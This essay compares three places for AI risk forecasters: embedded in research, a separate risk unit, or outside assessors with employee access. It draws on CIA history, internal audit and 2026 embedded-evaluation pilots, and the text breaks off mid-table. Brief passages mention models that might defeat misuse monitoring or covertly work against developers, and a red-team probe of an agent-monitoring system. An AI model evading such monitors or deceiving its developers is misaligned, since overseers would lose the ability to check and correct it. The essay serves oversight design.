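The CIA put analysts beside operations staff long before AI companies faced this choice. In 1985 President Reagan set up a task force on terrorism, led by Vice President Bush, that recommended a center to combine intelligence from every source. The CIA then created the Counterterrorist Center (later the Counterterrorism Center), where analysts worked with the officers who collected intelligence and ran operations.

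The most detailed public accounts of the Center cover its work before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's staff found in *The Performance of the Intelligence Community* that the Center formally reported to the Director of Central Intelligence but was "effectively embedded" in the directorate that ran operations. It gave priority to tactical analysis, which supports particular operations, over strategic analysis, which looks for wider patterns. As late as 1997 the Center described Osama bin Laden as a financier of terrorism, although new information showed that he led his own organisation. It also never analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon, so it had no list of warning signs, such as suspects learning to fly large jets. The Center set up a branch for strategic assessment only in July 2001, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

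The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) similarly found that concentrating on operations brought the Center many successes but made it less effective at coordinating strategy across the intelligence agencies. Besides embedding, the commission's staff blamed budget cuts and a growing demand for daily reports, which took time away from strategic analysis in other parts of the intelligence community.

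Despite this history, CIA Director John Brennan applied the model across the agency in 2015. The Press Herald reported that ten new "mission centers" based on the Counterterrorism Center would replace decades-old divisions. Brennan (2015), in *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce*, told staff that the agency's greatest successes came from collaboration among its parts. He wanted analysts, operators and technical staff to bring their skills to the same problem quickly. Each center had its own head and belonged to no single directorate. The directorates remained responsible for professional standards, officer development, and a strategic view across regions and issues.

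Brookings' *The CIA and the cult of reorganization*, a commentary published soon after the announcement, described closer contact between analysts and collectors as the plan's main advantage. Analysts would better understand where their information came from, and collectors would learn which gaps mattered most. Forecasters at an AI company could likewise benefit from knowing how researchers produced a test result. But the commentary also argued that the plan as a whole was certain to cause disruption and might not bring any gains.

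Two years later, the next director, Mike Pompeo, told staff in CIA's *Message from the Director* that the centers had produced "more powerful analysis and operations". He had also heard frustration about the lack of a clear chain of command, but he kept the centers and added one for Korea. The agency still uses the model, and The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division* reported that its cyber intelligence unit became a full mission center in October 2025. Successive directors evidently found the arrangement useful, but none of these accounts includes a measure of whether the analysts' forecasts became more accurate.

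### Whether embedded forecasters adopt the project's goals

A forecaster who helps plan a training run may start to want it to succeed. Brookings thought that working beside operators would rarely compromise CIA analysis, except in covert action, where it cited some bad experiences in Central America in the 1980s. It considered pressure from policymakers a separate and greater danger. Its view of operators is less reassuring for an AI company, because research leaders there fill both roles. They produce the evidence, run the project and help decide whether it continues.

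Supporters of embedding can reply that a company could copy Brennan's division of responsibilities. Forecasters would work with researchers every day, but managers outside research would set the forecasters' professional standards and decide their promotions. This would protect forecasters from a research leader who disliked a forecast, although Brookings warned that it can weaken the link between doing useful work and getting promoted. OpenAI did not adopt this protection in its July merger, since its safety managers now report to the Vice President of Research and Safety.

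CIA analysts have long worked in policymaking units for a year or two at a time. Davis suggested that they could also join one for a week or even a day, as long as nobody presented their policy work as an intelligence assessment. Similarly, a forecaster could help researchers plan a safer run and leave a colleague to estimate its risk.

These are good answers to the worry about loyalty, but they don't prevent urgent work from crowding out long-range forecasting. In *The CIA Reorganization and the Middle East*, Nakhleh warned that the mission centers could favour current activity over long-term analysis, as the Counterterrorism Center had. Even an embedded forecaster who is honest about the risks might likewise spend every week on problems with the current training run and never forecast the risks of the model after next. Brookings saw no reason why a center could not do good long-range work.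 That is true if some of its staff have no other duties, but the Counterterrorist Center did not create a branch for that work until two months before the attacks.

### Whether anyone has the whole picture

TNW raised a different objection to OpenAI's changes in 2026. It said that after separate specialists took charge of biology and cybersecurity, "no single team now holds the whole picture." OpenAI replied that the specialists share a manager.

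Suppose a biology specialist puts the chance of serious misuse at 2% if the company's monitoring works and 20% if it fails, and a cyber specialist thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can defeat the monitoring. The overall risk of serious misuse is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. If the biology specialist assumes the monitoring will work and reports 2%, managers see just over a quarter of the risk, even though neither specialist has made a mistake about their own subject.

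The Counterterrorist Center made this kind of error with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. Its managers made the branch that captured and transferred suspects mainly responsible for him. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that the Center therefore made poor use of its analysts and its bin Laden unit. Staff treated Mohammed as an important man to catch but missed the significance of reports from 2000 and 2001 that he was a senior figure in al-Qaeda, including an allegation that he was sending terrorists to the United States. The 9/11 Commission's staff described a similar failure. By 1998, one analyst had written a long paper on bin Laden's organisation, but her supervisor divided the subject into four papers and gave them to other analysts, who had not finished two of them by the time of the attacks.

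Embedding doesn't require a company to divide the work by subject, since one team could sit inside research and cover every risk. Independent units have specialists too, and Brookings pointed out that every organisational chart leaves gaps between groups. But embedding makes division more tempting, because forecasters who want to be near the work will tend to follow separate projects. A shared manager is not enough, since the units that tracked Mohammed all belonged to the same Center. Someone must be responsible for the combined estimate and have the authority to make the specialists explain the assumptions behind theirs.

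## The case for a separate unit inside the company

People who want a separate unit think that nobody should estimate the dangers of a project that determines their pay and promotion. If a research leader wants to start a training run and also writes the forecasters' performance reviews, the forecasters may lower their forecasts without being told to, since much of their evidence has more than one reasonable reading. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that staff who test models they helped build may play down worrying results, sometimes without realising it.

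Small concessions can add up. Suppose a forecast of whether a model will cross the cyber threshold within 90 days depends on five judgement calls, such as how much the model's hacking would improve with better prompting. A forecaster who takes the reassuring view each time, lowering the estimate by three percentage points, ends up 15 points too low. None of the five choices would look like misconduct, but the total is more than the bias of about 11 points that was enough to cancel the embedded team's advantage in accuracy in the earlier hypothetical example.

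### Kent's compromise

Sherman Kent had seen analysts put to work directly for policymakers. During the Second World War he worked in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, a forerunner of the CIA, and in 1945 the branch moved to the State Department. Davis recounts that the department then scattered the analysts among its regional policy bureaus, under the assistant secretaries who ran them. Kent resigned in mid-1946 and later wrote *Strategic Intelligence*.

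Kent expected several problems when analysts worked for policymakers. Their bosses would use them as extra operations staff or fill their days with trivial questions, and research standards would slip. He thought good administration could at least partly fix these problems, but he saw no way to stop analysts from shading their findings to suit their bosses. That bias could favor official American policy or the "slant" or "line" of a particular office. The latter resembles a research group's confidence in its own project.

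Kent wanted intelligence to be close enough to policymakers to get as much guidance as possible, but not "so close that it loses its objectivity and integrity of judgement". He considered too much distance the greater danger, so he recommended keeping analysts administratively separate while using every known method to familiarise them and policymakers with each other's organisations. A forecasting unit could follow this advice by sitting among researchers and reading their training plans, while a manager outside research decided its members' pay. A unit that saw only finished test reports would be too far from the research by Kent's standard.

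Kent also allowed some of what his critic Willmoore Kendall wanted. If policymakers asked, analysts could compare courses of action, as long as they did not indicate a preference. A separate unit could therefore estimate the risk of each training plan and leave the choice to research leaders.

However, Kent gave no test for when analysts have come too close, and he relied mostly on his own experience. Brown (2020) writes in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* that few things are more sacred to American intelligence than Kent's teachings. This shows that the profession finds them persuasive, but it is not evidence that separate analysts forecast better.

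### The three lines model

The three lines model separates the people in a company who take risks from the people who check those risks. Schuett reports that most listed companies use the model and that it is especially popular in finance. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, maintains the model and published its latest version in July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

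The "first line" is the managers and staff who run the business and are responsible for keeping its risks acceptable. In a bank, it includes the people who make loans. The "second line" is specialists, often under a chief risk officer, who monitor those risks and challenge the first line. The "third line" is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly.

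The board protects the auditors from management. Under the version of the model that the IIA replaced in July, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the chief auditor without managers present. Auditors have free access to the people and data they need. In return, they stay out of management decisions and do not vouch for work they are or recently were responsible for.

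Risk specialists have weaker protection. The IIA allowed a chief risk officer to report directly to the board, and noted that the law requires such arrangements at some financial institutions. But it said that specialists who contribute to management's decisions are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line. It also allowed companies to combine the people who own a risk with those who challenge them. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the IIA has kept the model's basic structure but now expects specialists to have enough organisational separation to spot patterns and emerging risks. OpenAI's July merger, which put safety staff under a research executive, seems to fit the old version more easily than the new one.

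### Where a forecasting team would sit

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests how an AI developer could use the three lines model. Researchers are responsible for the risks, and their head reports to the chief executive. A risk management team, which can include technical safety and security staff, challenges the researchers and reports to the board or its risk committee. A forecasting team could sit in any of the three lines, but its job would depend on which one.

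| Place in the company | Who the team answers to | What it does about the 90-day cyber forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (first line) | Head of research | Makes the forecast while helping to plan the run | The leader who wants the run controls the team's pay |
| Risk management (second line) | Chief risk officer, with access to the board | Makes its own forecast and challenges the researchers' assumptions | It needs data from researchers and is still part of management |
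| Internal audit (third line) | The board | Checks how others made the forecast | It cannot make the forecast without giving up its independence |

A separate forecasting unit belongs in risk management, where internal auditors can review its work. Internal audit looks like the most independent place for forecasters, but if auditors estimated the 90-day risk themselves, nobody inside the company could independently check their estimate. Schuett describes a division of work in which the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is and the chief auditor tells it how much to trust that estimate.

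The chief risk officer should not decide whether the training run goes ahead. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes this officer accountable for the risk management process but leaves the risk decisions to other executives. Research leaders would still choose whether to disconnect the training environment from the internet, and would be responsible for the result. A risk officer who had approved the run would have a personal reason to keep believing it was safe.

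Few AI companies had anything like this arrangement in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies and found that none had a central function to coordinate all its AI risk management. Seven scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive for these risks, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and it was unclear whether this person made decisions or challenged them. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives the officer a role in approving Risk Reports, which suggests that the officer makes decisions.

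### What internal auditors could check

Schuett, who works at GovAI, bases much of his case on gaps in what boards know. Outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Safety frameworks make this more serious because they can require a company to pause development. A pause is expensive, so the people running a project have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Internal auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its framework. They could also ask why it skipped certain tests, and give employees a confidential way to raise concerns if a research leader threatens to fire them.

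Because there are so few major models to check forecasts against, auditors could examine how a team's forecasts change. Suppose forecasters record their estimates just before and after each meeting with research leaders, and 16 of 20 estimates fall. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 16 would fall only about six times in a thousand. The auditors would then need to find out whether the leaders had supplied new evidence or merely objected.

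Schuett concedes that audits cause friction and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and other improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors who found flaws in that work might have delayed the release by weeks or months more. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. The benefits also depend on who is on the audit team, and few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett still thinks the benefits outweigh these limits, but he wants companies to use outside auditors as well and expects regulation will eventually be necessary.

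The evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention. But that link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to invest in good auditors, and preventing fraud is quite different from correcting a forecast of what an unfinished AI model will be able to do.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into four practical choices, starting with what to audit. Auditors can test a model's dangerous abilities directly, but this takes scarce specialists and can delay a release, and the results soon go out of date. They can also examine the systems around the model, such as monitoring and access controls, or the rules for who makes decisions and how warnings reach those people. Audits of decision-making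 cost less and stay valid for longer. A forecasting team would need this kind of audit plus some technical checking, because an auditor who can't follow the training evidence may mistake a well-documented guess for a sound forecast.

The other choices are who employs the auditors, how often they work and what they may see. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists, since the company can then give each person a different level of access. Employees are less of a security risk than a fully outsourced team but raise more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, at which rate a company with annual audits could release three models between audits. Quarterly or continuous audits would catch more problems but take up more of the safety staff's time. Access to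 test results and code makes an audit more reliable but increases the risk of a leak.

### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank regulators deal with a similar conflict of interest. Banks use statistical models to make predictions, and the people who build a model may not notice or admit its flaws. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on these reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

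In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance still calls for people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about changes. It is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It is also written for banks, not AI companies, but an equation that predicts a new model's hacking ability from its benchmark scores would be closer to the statistical models it covers than to the AI systems it excludes.

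Suppose an embedded team estimates a 20% chance of crossing the cyber threshold within 90 days, and a separate unit reviews the estimate. The company can test the reviewers' incentives by asking what would happen to them if they raised the estimate to 50% and the training run had to wait. They fail this test if research leaders set their bonuses, and they may fail it if much of their wealth is in company shares. To review the estimate competently, they must know how much hacking practice the run includes and be able to tell an early sign of ability from noise. They have influence if research leaders must respond to the 50% estimate in writing and keep the training environment off the internet until they have responded.

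An embedded team will usually be competent but have poor incentives. A separate unit with good incentives can easily know too little about the training run to forecast its risks well. Either team could lack influence.

The 2026 guidance also contains a point against separate units, which is that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". After fifteen years of supervising banks under the earlier guidance, the regulators chose not to require a particular structure, though they did ask banks to consider conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them.

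The guidance recommends comparing a model's predictions with what happened. A bank with thousands of borrowers can do this often enough to expose a biased model or a careless reviewer, but AI companies mostly can't. A frontier developer has only a handful of models a year, so it has more reason to protect its reviewers' incentives in advance.

### Whether anyone acts on the warnings

Opponents of a separate unit worry that it will file warnings nobody acts on, which TNW described as a danger of central risk teams. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) describes lecture notes from the 1970s in which Kent argued that a warning is complete only when the recipient "hears, believes, and acts". He thought analysts and policymakers were too distant for this to happen reliably. Analysts dreaded missing something important and so tended to warn too often, and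 policymakers knew this and discounted what they heard. Acting on a warning was also much harder than giving one, since even a minor crisis in a small country might create work for a hundred officials.

Separating forecasters from research leaders removes one source of bias, but a separate unit could develop the same habit of overstating risk if the company blamed it for missed dangers and never for unnecessary delays. If that pressure made the independent team in the earlier example overstate risk by 10 points, its mean squared error would rise from 225 to 325, well above the embedded team's 200.

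Supporters of a separate unit suggest ways to keep its warnings from being ignored. The company can decide in advance what a forecast will trigger. If the unit puts the risk at 30%, for example, research leaders might have to isolate the training run or give the board written reasons for not doing so. The company can also score the unit on many smaller questions, such as whether a model will solve a particular hacking exercise by next month, so that false alarms count against it. Kent suggested more talk between the two sides. Davis adds that policymakers should help choose which dangers analysts watch and which signs should raise the alarm, because they would then trust it more. Embedded forecasters' warnings can also go unheeded when a research leader is in a hurry.

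More talk can also lead analysts to adopt policymakers' assumptions. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Four of the president's leading advisers on the Soviet Union later told Kent that they had believed the estimate. The analysts worked for separate organisations, but they and the advisers shared a mistaken view of Soviet caution. A forecasting unit with its own budget could likewise share research leaders' belief that a model is nowhere near the cyber threshold.

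### Whether employees can be independent

A separate unit's members still work for the company and may own shares in it. Supporters can reply that these forecasters are less dependent than embedded ones, because the people with the most direct interest in the training run don't decide their pay. The company could reduce this dependence further by paying forecasters in cash rather than shares and having the board approve their bonuses. Schuett also sees an advantage in keeping auditors inside the company, since employees can show them sensitive information with less risk of a leak.

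How well a board can protect a forecaster depends on how much power the board has. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how Anthropic divided control when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A forecaster who reports to the board can't count on its protection if employees and investors can overturn the board's decisions.

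A separate unit therefore protects forecasters better from one research leader than from the interests of the whole company. If a reassuring forecast would raise the share price, the chief risk officer and the directors may welcome it too. This is one reason Schuett wants outside auditors to complement internal ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and have scheduled board reviews for January.

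## The case for outside assessors with employees' access

Supporters of outside assessors argue that a company can give people desks, laptops and permission to read its test results without paying their salaries or deciding their promotions. If so, it can have both inside knowledge and independent judgement. Those who argue for an embedded team and those who argue for a separate unit both assume that the people who see a company's research must work for it.

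In the earlier hypothetical, the embedded team's mean squared error was 200 and the independent team's was 225. An assessor with the embedded team's information and no bias would have an error of 10² + 0² = 100. Poor access would remove most of that gain. If an unbiased assessor's forecasts had a standard deviation of 14 points, the error would be 196, almost the same as the embedded team's.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for giving outside assessors employees' access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted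 to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the break-in did happen during OpenAI's internal testing, so a check just before release would have missed it.

### The September 2026 pledges

Dario Amodei made the first pledge to use embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that he described Anthropic as "unilaterally committing" to them as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

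Of the two firm pledges, only Amodei's was for an ongoing arrangement. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise with an auditor who reads documents and never sits near a researcher, so it is weaker than Altman's offer.

### GovAI's design

In a paper for GovAI published on 21 September, Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also want the company to give a reason if it refuses a request.

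Evaluators who work on site can use sensitive systems under physical security and ask nearby staff about anything surprising. But they may also come across trade secrets by accident, uncover something embarrassing or illegal, and take up busy staff's time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by supervising visitors, limiting what they take away and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

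The paper divides the design into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | All three at a minimum, and other areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
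| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
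| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if the company fails to act |

The company could redact sensitive information from a report, but not findings just because it disliked them. It would also have to publish a plan for adopting the recommendations it accepted.

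Charnock and colleagues had little experience to draw on. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. These visits show that outsiders can find things insiders miss. But both were brief and narrow, and neither tested whether outsiders can predict what a future model will do.

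### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Some signatories worked for organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors, such as Transluce and METR, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

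The letter's first condition is that evaluators should be independent of the AI company, which should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find. The second is that each company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.

Under the third condition, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. They should be able to give the board prompt, unfiltered reports, and companies should have only a limited time to request redactions. The fourth would protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and keep their funding secure if their conclusions are unflattering. Under the last, evaluators would have the same access as senior employees doing comparable assessments, including private conversations with staff.

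For forecasting, the second condition may be more useful than it looks. If two groups see the same evidence and one estimates a 20% risk while the other estimates 60%, a board learns that they disagree. It would not see that disagreement if the groups reported a single agreed figure of 40%.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

By the end of September, OpenAI had set out its own terms for assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. It also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions.

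On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their access includes checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through training.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
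| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints and records of training, tests and monitoring from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

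Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's six-week visit starts in early December, and the organization intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring.

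Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar redaction rules and one tighter restriction that bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

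OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Apollo Research usually asks the organisations it assesses for a market-rate fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result and doesn't let staff assess companies in which they have a financial interest.

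### Whether the pilot keeps Altman's promise

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilot and its choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but said it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He read this as a retreat to the weaker accord, and hoped he was wrong. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

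Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, gave more specific objections in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

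OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask the company to confirm what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about what OpenAI has granted so far. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI defends the restrictions as a starting point and doesn't deny them. The pilot could still grow into what Altman promised. The fuller assessment Transluce hopes to carry out in 2027 will be an early test of this, because by then OpenAI will have had a chance to see whether hosting assessors for six weeks caused the leaks and delays it wanted to avoid.

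### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's first partner after the pledge was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It described embedded evaluators as people who could watch models develop during training and speak directly to employees. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

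On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could require some redactions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and talking to Hugging Face.

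Google has moved more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI, and does not appear to have announced an embedded assessment like theirs. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed public statements by leaders including Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", and Google is one of the companies that agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December.

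### What assessors would need in order to forecast

OpenAI's assessors are checking how existing models behave and whether the company's tests and safeguards work. Someone forecasting whether the next model will cross the cyber threshold within 90 days also needs the training plan, the compute schedule (which shows how large the run is and when it starts), and early results from the run.

Under the terms described by OpenAI and its assessors, the assessors get some of the early results but have no right to see plans for runs that have not started. METR could in principle give successive checkpoints the same hacking exercises and extrapolate from the scores, but it would probably need OpenAI's agreement because its assignment is to look for misbehaviour in one run.

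GovAI's design would not fill the gap by itself. In its alignment assessments, evaluators would ask whether current methods will still work on more capable models. Charnock and colleagues also mention that assessors might one day check whether companies keep promises to slow down, which would require access to compute schedules. But they base assessors' access on what comparable employees see, so if a company's own forecasters have no guaranteed right to see its training plans, the assessors wouldn't have one either.

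METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models came closest to a forecast. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

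If a model would have reached a dangerous ability in twelve months at the old rate, it would take six months at twice that rate, and between about four and nine months across METR's range. To narrow the range, a forecaster would want to know why progress sped up and whether the cause will last. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rest came from buying more computing power, the forecast also depends on Anthropic's next orders for chips. Anthropic (2026) lists compute and training information among the things it can't share publicly for commercial reasons.

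Even so, the access let METR question how Anthropic had described its own progress. In August, Anthropic estimated in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, just under Anthropic's early-warning threshold of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. An employee who reached that conclusion would have found it much harder to publish.

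Other people can then build forecasts on what assessors publish. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's public report to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also found that superintelligence could arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so this forecast drew on METR's conclusions without most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Readers who want to judge the extrapolation also lack most of that evidence.

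OpenAI's publication rules would cause more trouble for forecasters than for testers. A forecast about the next model relies heavily on internal-only models, which Transluce can't write about in public. Much of what researchers know about an unfinished training run is also opinion, such as a hunch that the model will be unusually good at hacking. Apollo couldn't independently confirm such a hunch, so it would need OpenAI's approval to publish it. A delay of a few weeks gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone reads about it, but it uses up a large part of a 90-day forecast. The assessors could avoid some of these problems by giving their forecasts to the board privately, as long as the board was willing to act on them.

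### Dependence on the host

An outside assessor may not need the company's money, but it still depends on the company for access. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the study of AI progress, only free use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI, however, decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond the original agreement, and the two have not settled the details of the 2027 assessment. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping to be invited back, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism, much as a bonus might for an employee.

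METR's experience at Anthropic is more encouraging. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, criticising the small sample and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic gave METR wider access later that year. But this is one case, at a company whose chief executive was campaigning for outside evaluation, and METR is so well known that excluding it would have attracted attention. A smaller organisation might feel less safe criticising a developer.

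Assessors can protect themselves a little by reporting what they asked for and what the company refused, as Transluce plans to do. If OpenAI turned down a request for its compute schedule, the public would at least learn about the refusal, though this would help only if someone cared. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies withhold access or resources, or give the findings little weight in their decisions.

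Legislators could make assessors less dependent on invitations. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking and meat production, where American law provides for on-site inspections. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. These companies can't refuse an audit, but an auditor can check compliance without seeing the plan for the next training run. To help forecasters, a law would have to give assessors the right to see that plan before the run begins.

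## Does closeness to decision-makers distort the forecast?

Closeness to decision-makers has distorted several well-known intelligence assessments. But leaders pressed analysts hardest after committing themselves in public, and they then pressed distant analysts as well as close ones. These cases show how forecasts become distorted, but not by how much. Economists can measure the bias in budget forecasts, because governments publish them every year and they can be compared with what happened.

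### Five ways to bend an assessment

Leaders seldom need to order analysts to change an answer. In his dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), the political scientist Joshua Rovner found few clear examples of such orders. An order can cause a scandal if it leaks, and hints often work just as well. "You don't have to issue an edict, or twist arms, or be overt," said Paul O'Neill, a former Treasury Secretary. A leader can instead choose who writes the assessment, pick a convenient question, or keep sending drafts back. Analysts may also censor themselves before anyone asks.

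A separate reporting line helps more with some of these problems than with others.

| Way of bending | Example at an AI company | What a separate reporting line changes |
|---|---|---|
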